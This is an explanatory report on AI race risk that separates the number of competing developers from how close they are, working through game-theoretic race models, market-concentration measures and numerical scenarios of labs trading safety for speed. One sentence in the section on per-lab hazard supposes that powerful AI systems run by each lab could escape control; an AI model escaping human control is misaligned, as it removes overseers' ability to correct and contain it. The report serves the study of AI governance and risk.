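# Number of Competitors and Closeness of Competition in AI Race Risk

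## What is the difference between the number of competitors and the closeness of competition?

In an AI race, several developers each try to build a more capable AI system before the others do, because arriving first brings a large advantage. The competitors can be companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, or states. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race between the United States and China could start from the belief that the first country to build human-level AI might dominate the world, although they think China does not yet appear bent on such a race.

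The worry about AI races is that competitors will save time by taking less care. The strength of this temptation may depend on how many developers compete and on how far apart they are. These are different things, because a race can have many competitors without being close and can be close with only two. Writers on AI risk often conflate them. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), for example, the philosopher Bostrom moves within a paragraph from discussing a closer race to discussing a larger number of actors near the state of the art.

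### Why speed can cost safety

Safety work takes up time and performance that could otherwise help a developer get ahead. Bostrom imagines a control mechanism that takes six months to build and test, and that engineers can start on only after the rest of an AI system works. If rivals are close behind, a team that stops to do this work may lose the lead to a less careful team. Choosing a safe system can also mean giving up the lead if it runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

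*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its computing power among serving customers, research that makes systems more capable, and research that makes them safer, so more for one use means less for the others. In Gan's numerical scenario, a lab at full speed puts 50 percent into capability research and 5 percent into safety research. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, and a year of it at that rate reduces the danger at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. A lab that takes longer to reach a given capability therefore knows more about safety when it gets there. These figures are assumptions, and Gan does not present them as estimates of any real lab.

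Even in this model, slowing down does not always reduce risk. Gan separates the risk of training a new, stronger system from the risk of having a system of a given capability in use, which accumulates every month. If only the second risk exists, and it stays constant except where safety research reduces it, slowing down adds to the total risk. Competition does not always encourage haste, either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, lists liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems among the factors that can change the outcome.

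### Race models and equilibrium

A race model is a mathematical model in which competitors trade safety for a better chance of finishing first. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) includes a simple one that researchers have used as a game in experiments. Two companies move in rounds. A safe move takes a company one step forward and costs it something. An unsafe move takes it one and a half steps forward and raises the chance that it loses everything it has earned. The race ends without warning, after nine rounds on average, and the company in front wins a prize. After nine rounds, a company that always moves unsafely is 4.5 steps ahead of one that always moves safely (own calculation).

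Theorists predict what competitors will do in such a game by looking for an equilibrium, which is a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose two equally capable labs compete for a prize worth 100. If both are careful, each wins half the time and expects 50. If only one hurries, it is certain to finish first, but there is a 30 percent chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, so it expects 70 and the careful lab expects 0. If both hurry, with the same chance of disaster, each expects 35. Being careful is not an equilibrium, because either lab could go from 50 to 70 by hurrying. The equilibrium is for both to hurry, since a lab that turned careful alone would fall from 35 to 0, even though each would expect 50 if both were careful.

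If the chance of disaster rises to 60 percent, a lab that hurries alone expects 40, less than the 50 it gets if both are careful, so mutual care becomes an equilibrium alongside mutual haste. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a related pattern in a much richer model, where two firms can change their speed at any moment. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate risk, racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria, and at high risk only mutual restraint is.

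The invented example holds two things fixed without drawing attention to them. There are two labs, and they are level.

### Four invented races

The number of competitors, n, is how many developers are in the race. The gap is the difference in capability between the leader and the second-placed developer, and a smaller gap means a closer race. Lead time measures this gap as the number of months the second-placed developer needs to reach the leader's present capability. The frontier is the highest capability that any developer has reached by a given date.

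The table shows four hypothetical races that differ only in the number of competitors and the closeness of competition. In the last race, five evenly matched labs trail one leader.

| Race | Number, all counted | Lead time of first over second | Number within six months of the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two level labs | 2 | none | 2 |
| Two labs a year apart | 2 | 12 months | 1 |
| Six level labs | 6 | none | 6 |
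| Six labs, one a year ahead | 6 | 12 months | 1 |

If a race between two equally advanced labs grows to six equally advanced labs, the number of competitors changes but the closeness of competition does not. If one of the two labs instead moves a year ahead, only closeness changes. Two labs a year apart differ from six equally advanced labs in both respects, so if the six labs take more risks, comparing the two races cannot show whether the four extra labs or the lack of a gap is responsible.

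In Bostrom's example, control work takes a lab six months. A lab that is a year ahead of its nearest rival can do the work and still lead by six months, whether it has one rival or five. If the labs are level, a lab that does the work alone falls six months behind and loses the lead, again whether it has one rival or five. Whether it matters that five rivals pass it instead of one is a question about the number of competitors, not the closeness of competition.

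The capability gap and the lead time can change at different rates. In Gan's scenario, progress speeds up because AI systems help with AI research. A lab at full speed takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and about 3 months to cover the second. If a follower repeats the leader's path, a gap of half the scale equals a lead of about 15 months at the beginning of the race and about 3 months at the end (own calculation). A leader may therefore have less and less time in which to pause, even if its margin on capability tests stays the same.

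Modellers have often varied either the number of competitors or the closeness of competition and kept the other simple. Gan studies how a race among similar labs changes as more labs join. Fudenberg and Koh keep the number of labs at two and vary the gap between them. They point to a comparable division in the older economics of research races, where some economists modelled how market structure relates to research intensity and others modelled when a laggard gives up or leaps ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, which takes the number of teams as an input and treats the gap between them as random.

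### What each word can mean

The number of competitors depends on who counts as a competitor. If the competitors are states, the race that Rendall and colleagues describe has two, however many companies each country has. If they are companies, the number depends on how good a company must be to qualify. *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), a policy brief from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports that the number of language model developers rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. It reports far fewer at what it calls the economic frontier, where the number rose from 2 to 8 in three years.

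The eight developers are on the economic frontier, which is the best performance available at each price. A developer can reach that frontier with a cheap model of middling quality, so being on it doesn't mean being close to the most capable system in the world. Neither eight nor 47 is quite the right count of developers who might first build a dangerous system, though 47 is clearly too broad.

Counting only developers near the frontier of capability mixes closeness into the number, because a lab is counted only if it is close enough to the leader. As the last column of the table shows, a cut-off of six months gives a count of one both for two labs a year apart and for six labs with one a year ahead of the rest. If the five followers then catch up to five months behind, the count rises from one to six although no lab has entered the race. With a cut-off of eighteen months, the count would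 have been six all along. A count of frontier developers is still useful if it is reported with its cut-off and nobody takes a rise in it as proof of new entrants.

Closeness has at least three meanings, including the gap between the first and second labs and the leader's distance from the whole field. The gap between first and second matters most to a leader deciding whether it can pause without being overtaken, but the distance to the whole field can be quite different. Suppose that the second of six labs is one month behind the leader and the other four are two years behind. The leader has a close rival, yet the average lag across the five followers is about 19 months (own calculation), which describes none of them.

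Another way to judge closeness is by how often the lead changes hands. The OECD brief does this when it calls leadership highly contested because developers stay on the economic frontier for only a few months. But turnover is different from the size of the gap. Two labs that release new systems in alternate quarters may each jump well ahead of the other, so that the lead changes often while the gap on any given day is wide. A lab that is always one week ahead never loses the lead, even though the race is very close. Some of the turnover may also come from the timing of releases. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms hold capabilities internally before deploying them, and in their model a longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond. Estimates of the gap based on public releases may therefore be too high or too low.

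### How one index can hide the difference

Economists have long had this problem with market concentration. *The Anatomy of Concentration* (Ahern, Kong and Yan, 2024) splits concentration into two properties, the number of firms and the evenness of their market shares. The usual measure, the Herfindahl index, combines both in the sum of the squared market shares. *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index and the Distribution of Social Surplus* (Spiegel, 2021) describes the index as a standard tool for assessing the intensity of competition. A higher value means a more concentrated market.

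A little algebra takes the index apart. Write s₁ to sₙ for the shares of n firms. The shares add up to 1, so their average is 1/n. Their variance σ² is the average squared distance from that average, which comes to (s₁² + … + sₙ²)/n − 1/n². Multiply by n and rearrange:

H = s₁² + … + sₙ² = 1/n + nσ²

The first term depends only on the number of firms. The second is zero when all shares are equal and grows as they become less equal. Two equal firms have an index of 0.50, all of it from the first term. Four firms with shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent have an index of 0.52, with 0.25 from the number of firms and 0.27 from their unequal shares. The two markets have almost the same index, even though the second has twice as many firms and one of them is dominant.

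Ahern and colleagues treat the Herfindahl index as one of a family of measures that give different weights to the number of firms and the evenness of their shares. They express each measure in "effective firms", the number of equal-sized firms that would give the same result. Two equal firms count as two on every measure. The market with shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent has 4 effective firms if only the count matters, about 2.6 if count and evenness have equal weight, and about 1.9 with the Herfindahl weights (own calculation). Whether it is more concentrated than the market with two equal firms therefore depends on the weights.

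The choice of weighting also matters with real data. Ahern and colleagues applied three weightings to employment in American industries, leaving out firms with fewer than 20 employees. Between 1990 and 2020, the number of firms in the average industry rose from 941 to 1,106. The effective number of firms fell from 46.8 to 28.0 with the Herfindahl weighting but rose from 650 to 693 with equal weights. Ahern and colleagues call their data illustrative, but the data show that the number of firms can rise over thirty years while employment becomes less evenly spread among them.

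Another difficulty in an AI race is that market share does not measure capability. A lab with 70 percent of sales may be a week ahead of its nearest rival, or behind it, and a lab with no customers may have the most capable system. Spiegel shows that in many models of competition the index reflects how the gains from trade divide between firms and consumers, which is useful to a competition authority. But the index does not measure lead time, which determines whether a developer can stop for six months.

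Governments and labs can change the number of competitors and the closeness of the race separately or together. Suppose there are six labs and one is a year ahead of the others. If the leader gives its methods to one follower, and the follower catches up, the lead disappears but there are still six labs. If a government pays for a seventh lab that starts two years behind the leader, the number rises and the lead stays at a year. If two of the original followers merge and work no faster than before, the number falls to five and the lead doesn't change. But if the merged lab pools its computing power and gets within three months of the leader, there are fewer competitors in a closer race. The merger then makes the race safer only if having one fewer competitor reduces the danger by more than losing nine months of lead increases it.

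## In the best-known model of an AI race, do extra teams or smaller gaps raise the risk?

Armstrong and colleagues described their model in a 2013 report from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University. They concluded that adding teams to the race can increase the danger of a disaster. The abstract of the version published in the journal *AI and Society* in 2016 says the results point to ways of making AI development safer, with the added condition that the results persist in more realistic models.

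The model assigns each team's capability at random, so an extra team both adds a competitor and shrinks the average gap between the best team and the second-best. The formulas are simple enough to separate these two effects, and the result depends on what the teams know about one another.

### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is how well it would do in the race if it took no precautions. It also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's safety level affects the danger, because the other teams' systems are never used.

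A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its system works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins with a working system, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, reuse the model with an example enmity of 0.4, meaning a team regards a rival's victory as 40 percent as bad as a disaster. At an enmity of 1, losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster.

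Each team draws its capability independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and μ, the capability spread, so every value in that range is equally likely. Complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point, so a larger μ makes capability matter more compared with cutting corners. If μ is 0.5, a completely safe team with the highest possible capability would lose to a team with the lowest possible capability that took no precautions. If μ is 5, the more capable of two teams would win 64 percent of the time even if it were completely safe and its rival took no precautions (own calculation).

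Armstrong and colleagues work out the equilibrium for three cases. In the first, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. They think this is close to the real situation, since organisations know their resources but not how hard AI is to build or which approach will work. In the second case, called private information, each team knows only its own capability. In the third, called public information, every team knows every team's capability.

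### When every team knows every capability

Suppose the leader chooses safety s and is ahead of the second team by a gap Δ. To overtake, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then win with a system that works with a probability of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking does not pay as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

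The leader chooses the highest safety level that gives the second team no reason to overtake it. This level is Δ/e, capped at 1. Teams further down would have to give up even more safety to win, so they have less reason to try than the second team.

If two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the gap is 0.3. At an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of a disaster is 70 percent. At an enmity of 0.5, those figures are 0.6 and 40 percent. Halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling the gap. Bova and colleagues apply this to an agreement, made by all the firms beforehand, that the winner will give part of its profits to good causes. Losing is then less bad compared with a disaster, so the leader can be safer at the same gap.

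The number of teams does not appear in the leader's rule at all. It matters only because it changes which gaps are likely. On average, n random points divide the range from 0 to μ into n + 1 stretches of equal length, and the gap at the top is one of these stretches, so the expected gap is μ/(n + 1). If μ is less than e, the leader is never completely safe, and the probability of a disaster is

1 − μ/(e(n + 1)),

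which is 1 minus the expected gap divided by the enmity. With μ = 0.45 and e = 1, two teams have an expected gap of 0.15 and a risk of 85 percent. Five teams have an expected gap of 0.075 and a risk of 92.5 percent (own calculation).

If μ is more than e, the gap is sometimes wider than the leader needs for complete safety, and the extra width does not reduce the risk. Armstrong and colleagues' formula for this range accounts for the extra width with one more term, (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ). The risk then depends on how often each size of gap occurs as well as on the average gap, but the number of teams still affects the risk only by changing the gap.

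### When nobody knows any capability

Teams that know nothing about capabilities are all in the same position, so in equilibrium they all choose the same safety and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ. Each time the cut turns a rival's victory into its own, it gets about s instead of (1 − e)s, a gain of es. But it also makes its own system more dangerous by ε, which matters only if it wins, and it had a 1/n chance of doing that anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

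es/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

If μ is at least en, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). With μ = 0.45 and e = 1 again, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 77.5 to 91 percent (own calculation).

The extra risk appears to come only from the number of competitors. A team with a one in five chance of winning will probably never use its system, so it has less reason to worry about the system's safety than a team with a one in two chance. The gap between teams does not seem to contribute to the extra risk, since no team can see the gap.

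Closeness does, however, affect the benefit of cutting safety. A small cut changes the winner only if the team making it would have come second and was almost level with the leader. The chance of coming second is 1/n, and the chance that the top two are within ε of each other is about nε/μ, which rises with n. The product is about ε/μ, which does not depend on n. If extra teams did not make near ties more common, the benefit of cutting safety would shrink in step with the cost, and the teams would choose the same safety however many there were (own calculation). More competitors therefore raise the risk in this case only because they also make the race closer.

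### When each team knows only its own capability

With private information, a team of capability x knows that all its rivals are weaker with probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. Suppose every team sets its safety at the same fraction k of its capability. A team that cuts its safety by ε then moves ahead of any rival whose capability is up to ε/(1 − k) higher than its own. Setting the gain from those extra victories equal to the added danger in the races it would have won anyway gives ke(n − 1) = 1 − k, and therefore

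s = x/(en − e + 1).

A team whose capability is at least en − e + 1 chooses complete safety.

With more rivals, a team of a given capability chooses less safety. At an enmity of 0.5, a team with a capability of 1 chooses a safety of 0.67 if it has one rival and 0.33 if it has four (own calculation). But adding teams also raises the winner's average capability. All the teams follow the same rule, so the most capable one always wins, and its capability averages nμ/(n + 1) for n teams, which is two thirds of μ for two teams and five sixths of μ for five. More capable teams choose more safety, so this works against the first effect.

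Armstrong and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger when μ is low and the second when μ is high. If μ is below en − e + 1, the probability of a disaster is 1 − μn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)). Above that value, the probability is (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ). The table shows the results of their formulas for all three cases at an enmity of 0.5 (own calculations).

| What teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
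|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

When μ is 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of a disaster from 3.0 to 1.3 percent, even though it also halves the expected gap from 1.67 to 0.83. With two teams, a team takes risks only if its capability is below 1.5. Both teams are below 1.5 in 9 percent of races, and the average chance of a disaster in those races is one third. With five teams, the threshold rises to 3, so each team is more likely to take risks. But the winner takes risks only if all five are below 3, which happens in 7.8 percent of races, and the average chance of a disaster in those races is one sixth.

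This result applies only when the danger is already small. At an enmity of 0.5, the risk is the same for two teams and five, about 5 percent, when μ is about 3.8 (own calculation). At any lower μ, five teams are more dangerous than two.

If the teams in the same race knew each other's capabilities, the risk would rise from 9.7 to 22 percent. The best of five highly capable teams has no reason to take risks if it knows only its own capability, but it cuts safety if it knows a rival is just behind. As Armstrong and colleagues explain, when teams know only their own capabilities, the race is dangerous only if every team is weak, which quickly becomes unlikely as μ rises or teams join. Extra teams make it more likely that the second team is close to the first, which is always dangerous when capabilities are public.

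Armstrong and colleagues write that extra teams strictly increase the danger when capabilities are either public or completely unknown. This isn't quite true for unknown capabilities, because if μ is high enough for all the teams to choose complete safety, one more team may leave the risk at zero, as it does in the top row of the table when μ is 5.

### Five teams with the same expected gap

To isolate the effect of the number of teams, one can add teams while widening the spread of capabilities to keep the expected gap the same. Two teams with μ = 0.45 have an expected gap of 0.15, as do five teams with μ = 0.9. The table shows the risk at an enmity of 1 (own calculations from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas).

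| | Two teams, μ = 0.45 | Five teams, μ = 0.45 | Five teams, μ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gap | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| Risk, nobody's capability known | 77.5% | 91% | 82% |
| Risk, only own capability known | 85% | 92.5% | 85% |
| Risk, everyone's capability known | 85% | 92.5% | 85% |

Restoring the expected gap removes the entire increase in risk with both public and private information. The private result is less obvious because those teams do not know the gap. It holds because, at an enmity of 1, the private race works like a sealed-bid auction. A team's capability corresponds to what the prize is worth to a bidder, its score to the bid, and its safety to the value a winning bidder keeps after paying. Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Competition on Prices with Numerous Firms*, note that when the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, the winner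 keeps, on average, the expected gap between the two highest values. A standard theorem in auction theory extends this average to auctions in which winners pay their own bids. The winner's average safety therefore equals the expected gap, however many teams there are.

When nobody's capability is known, a third of the increase remains, since the risk is 82 percent instead of 77.5. The average gap is the same as with two teams, but very small gaps are more common. The top two are within 0.01 of each other in 5.4 percent of races, compared with 4.4 percent for two teams with μ = 0.45. These near ties make it worthwhile to cut safety. If μ rises further, to 1.125, near ties become as rare as with two teams, and the risk returns to 77.5 percent (own calculation). The remaining increase is therefore still an effect of closeness, which the average gap does not fully measure.

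The number of teams has an effect separate from the gap only in the private-information case, when enmity is below 1. With an enmity of 0.5 and the same expected gap, the risk is 80 percent for two teams (μ = 0.45) and 75 percent for five teams (μ = 0.9), so the extra teams make the race slightly safer (own calculation).

Comparing two teams at μ = 0.45 with five at μ = 0.9 does not isolate the effect of the number of teams, because the two groups are racing to build different kinds of technology. Raising μ widens the gaps between teams, but it also makes capability matter more relative to cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues find that a higher μ lowers the risk in all three cases, and they regard μ as largely a property of the technology. Bova and colleagues similarly describe it as the difficulty of building the system relative to the difficulty of making it safe.

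### Does a race with more teams have to be closer?

A better test would add teams without changing the technology or narrowing the gap. This is impossible with the uniform distribution because no team's capability can exceed μ, so the best teams' capabilities get closer together as more teams join. Armstrong and colleagues assume this distribution without arguing for it, and other distributions behave differently.

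*A Spacing Estimator* (Kreider, 2026) gives formulas for the expected gap between neighbouring values in a random sample. For a uniform distribution, the gap is the width of the range divided by n + 1, where n is the number of draws, as in the race model. For an exponential distribution, in which larger values are steadily rarer but have no upper limit, extra draws raise the highest and second-highest values by the same amount on average, so the expected gap between them is the same for any number of draws.

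In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as the Pareto distribution economists often use for wealth, a few values are far larger than the rest. The top gap then grows as draws are added, because a new draw has enough chance of landing far above all the others to outweigh the crowding. The table shows the expected top gap for two draws and for five (own calculations).

| Distribution of capability | Two draws | Five draws |
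|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 1.13 | 0.67 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pareto, shape 2 and minimum 1 | 1.33 | 2.03 |

The rows use different scales, so only the change from left to right within each row is meaningful. Gabaix and colleagues studied this question because the same gap determines how far firms can raise prices above cost when customers' tastes vary at random. They found that the uniform distribution is an extreme case. Going from 10 firms to 1,000 cuts the markup to a hundredth of its original size if tastes are uniformly distributed, but only about halves it if they are normally distributed. If the same holds for the capabilities of AI developers, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas exaggerate how much closer a race becomes as more teams join.

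The exponential distribution provides the better test because the number of teams can rise while the technology and the pattern of gaps stay the same. If capabilities follow this distribution with a mean of 0.15 and enmity is 1, the probability of a disaster is about 85 percent in all three information cases, whether there are two teams or fifty (own calculation). With a Pareto distribution and public information, extra teams would make the race safer, because the leader would tend to be further ahead.

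The results so far assume that a new competitor's capability is drawn at random from the same distribution as everyone else's. A real entrant has a particular capability, and if all the teams know it, the entrant's effect on risk depends on where it ranks. The table (own calculations) adds a third team to the earlier example, which had two teams with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, an enmity of 1 and a risk of 70 percent.

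| Capability of the third team | Its rank | Gap at the top | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Third | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.8 | Second | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1.0 | First | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1.5 | First | 0.6 | 40% |

An entrant that ranks below second leaves the gap and the risk unchanged. A randomly drawn entrant is equally likely to take any rank, so a third team ranks below second one time in three and a sixth team two times in three (own calculation). The average gap shrinks only because of entrants that reach the top two, and some of those widen it.

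Armstrong and colleagues suggest that encouraging groups to merge is the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. By the same reasoning, however, if capabilities are public, a merger reduces the risk only if it widens the gap between the top two teams.

A weak entrant can still raise the risk if other teams don't know it is weak. With private information and an enmity of 0.5, a team with a capability of 1 cuts its safety from 0.67 to 0.33 when it faces four rivals instead of one, because it assumes that each of them may be as capable as any other team. If the three newcomers are in fact far behind, the team has given up safety to stay ahead of rivals that could not have beaten it.

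### What changes if the best team can lose

When teams' capabilities are public, an entrant below second place has no effect, partly because the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, call this a strong assumption, since research involves luck and a weaker team sometimes wins. They model a race between two states in which a higher score raises the chance of winning without guaranteeing it. The race is more decisive when a higher score raises that chance more sharply. They find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In less decisive races, the benefit of learning that the two states are far apart outweighs the harm of learning that they are close.

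Emery-Xu and colleagues do not vary the number of states, but their objection matters for larger races too. If a third-ranked team can win by luck, the leader has to consider it as well as the second team. An extra team could then affect the leader's choices without changing the gap between first and second. Armstrong and colleagues' result that the number of teams affects risk through this gap when capabilities are public is therefore most reliable for races in which a small lead almost guarantees victory.

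In other models, the number of competitors matters separately from the gap between them. In *Competition and Risk-Taking*, Gürtler, Struth and Thon (2022) vary the two independently in a model of a tournament, and find that contestants take more risk when there are more of them and also when they are closer together. Gan cites a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which a more fragmented industry shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed. But a smaller gap is not more dangerous in every model. In *International Races for Risky Technologies*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) describe a race between two bitter rivals in which the shared risk falls if the one behind catches up.

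## Why might equally matched labs take more risk when there are more of them?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra labs increase the danger mainly by narrowing the gap between the top two. A modeller can isolate the effect of the number of competitors by making all the labs identical. The labs then make the same choices and tie, so the gap is zero whether there are two labs or ten.

Adding labs to an evenly matched race can raise the total risk in two ways. Each lab may take bigger risks, or each may behave as before while more labs could cause a disaster. A rise in total risk therefore does not show whether competition has changed any lab's behaviour.

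### A race in which all labs are the same

In Gan's model, the labs race through a takeoff period, which runs from an AI system that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its own computing power to use for capability research. Safety research always gets 5 percent, so a lab becomes more dangerous only by going faster, which leaves it less time to learn about safety.

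A catastrophe at any lab destroys all of them. If there is no catastrophe, each lab has a business worth B, and one lab also wins a prize worth Π for commercial leadership. Arriving early makes a lab more likely to win the prize but does not guarantee it. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival by e^κ, where κ is the contest sensitivity. At Gan's value of κ, 0.075, a lab that arrives a year before both of its rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three arrive together.

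Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, which is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole takeoff period. A cumulative hazard of H means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), so a hazard of 1.39 corresponds to 75 percent. The value of a month is how much cumulative hazard falls if all the labs take one month longer, so a value of 5 percent means a fall of 0.05.

Each lab has a hurdle, the minimum value a month of delay must have for the lab to accept it. In the main scenario, a month of delay is worth a lot when labs are going fast and less as they slow down. Labs slow down until the value of another month falls to their hurdle, so a higher hurdle means a faster race.

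### The hurdle for a month's delay

Gan assumes that each of n labs carries 1/n of the industry's hazard. A lab that delays alone for a month therefore removes only 1/n as much hazard as all the labs would by delaying for a month together, so it gets less benefit from delaying when there are more labs.

The delay also has two costs. The lab's rewards come a month later, which costs it r, the monthly discount rate. Its chance of winning the prize also falls, by κ(n − 1)/n² if the labs were level. The lab's expected stake, which is everything it would lose in a catastrophe, is Π/n + B. As a share of that stake, the lost chance of the prize costs

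κ(n − 1)Π/(n(Π + nB)).

The lab accepts the delay if 1/n of the value of a month is at least r plus this amount. Multiplying by n gives the hurdle:

nr + κ(n − 1)Π/(Π + nB)

If a common rule made all the labs slow down together, none of them would lose any chance of the prize and each would get the full benefit, so the hurdle would be just r. (In this model the same is true if every lab publishes its capability findings at once, because nobody can then get ahead.)

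Gan sets r at 0.25 percent a month and Π at 3B. With three labs, a month's delay lowers a lab's one in three chance of winning by 1.67 percentage points. This loss is worth 0.05B, or 2.5 percent of the lab's 2B stake. Adding r gives 2.75 percent, and multiplying by three gives a hurdle of about 8.3 percent. The table shows the results for two to five labs. The cost of delay and the hurdle for five labs are this report's own calculations.

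| Labs | Cost of a month's delay to one lab | Hurdle | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 2.75% | 8.3% | 50% | 18.0 months | 75% |
| 4 | 2.7% | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

These probabilities describe a scenario and don't estimate the real danger. The 75 percent for three labs is an input. Gan took it from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, and then chose κ so that three labs would use half their computing power for capability research. The model then calculates how the risk changes when a lab leaves or joins. The risk stops rising at four labs only because they already use all their computing power, except the fixed safety share, for capability research.

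The probability of catastrophe in this scenario also depends on κ, which reflects how much arriving early matters. With three labs and κ half as large, the probability is 49 percent, slightly lower than with two labs and the original κ. A higher hurdle also does not always mean a faster race. If the takeoff period at full speed lasts nine months instead of 18, the value of a month peaks when labs spend 16 percent of their computing power on capability research, and falls if they go faster.

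Gan gives two reasons why the hurdle rises with the number of labs. Each lab bears a smaller share of the hazard that haste adds across the industry, and each extra rival is one more lab from which the prize can be won. But the cost column in the table hardly changes. A lab with more rivals wins less of the prize from each of them, and a month's head start adds only 1.2 percentage points to its chance of winning against four rivals, compared with 1.9 against one. A lab with less chance of the prize also has less to lose in a catastrophe. A month's delay reduces a lab's stake by 2.5 percent whether it has one rival or four. The hurdle is two and a half times as high with five labs as with two because a lab that delays alone removes a fifth of the hazard instead of half (own calculation).

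### Is a lab less dangerous when it has more rivals?

The increase in the hurdle therefore depends on assuming that each of n labs accounts for 1/n of the hazard. Under this assumption, a new lab makes every existing lab less dangerous. A lab working at the same speed accounts for half the industry's hazard with one rival and a fifth with four.

Gan chose this assumption so that adding labs would change the total hazard only by changing how fast the labs go, and does not claim that it describes the physical danger of an extra lab. It fits reasonably well in a race like Armstrong and colleagues', where only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Each of five evenly matched labs then has a one in five chance of being the lab that causes it. The assumption fits less well if every lab trains and runs its own powerful systems, any of which could escape control.

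Gan also tries the alternative, in which each lab carries a fixed amount of hazard, equal to a third of the total for three labs. The hurdle becomes

3r + 3κ(1 − 1/n)Π/(Π + nB).

This is three times what a lab itself loses by delaying, regardless of how many labs there are. The table shows the consequences (own calculations, partly interpolated from the paper's results).

| Labs | Hurdle | Computing power spent on capability research | Total probability of catastrophe |
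|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75% | 0.3% | 4% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 34% | 55% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 8.0% | 43% | 83% |
| 5 | 7.5% | 34% | 87% |

Gan reports that total risk rises with each added lab from one to five in the calibrated cases, but presents this as a numerical result, not a general theorem. Each lab's research share rises as the number of labs grows to three, then falls. Labs go at the same speed when there are five of them as when there are two, so the increase in total risk from 55 to 87 percent comes entirely from having three more labs that could cause a catastrophe, not from labs taking more risk.

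The totals are close to those in the main scenario, where risk rose from 53 to 81 percent, but the cause is different. Extra labs raise the risk by making everyone hurry if the danger belongs to the industry as a whole, but if each lab brings its own danger, they add to the risk even when nobody hurries more than before.

The first rival changes a lab's behaviour far more than any later one. A lab on its own has no prize to lose, so it goes very slowly, but adding one equal rival raises its hurdle tenfold.

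Each lab speeds up as rivals are added, but only up to a number of labs that depends on how much a losing lab keeps. If hazard is fixed per lab, the hurdle is highest with 1 + √(1 + Π/B) labs. Here Π is the value of the prize and B is the value of the business that each lab keeps anyway. The peak is at three labs when the prize is worth three times that business, and at five when it is worth 15 times as much (own calculation). Extra rivals are therefore more likely to make each lab hurry when the winner takes nearly everything, but a crowded race may leave each lab less interested in winning when losers still have a good business.

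### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In Gan's model, each new lab adds its own computing power, so five labs have two and a half times as much in total as two. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead divides a fixed pool of resources among the firms. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can match people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Firms split their resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows them down.

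Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when the pool of resources is divided among more firms, more of it goes to speed. Total speed and the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives both rise. Each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed as more firms enter, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school.

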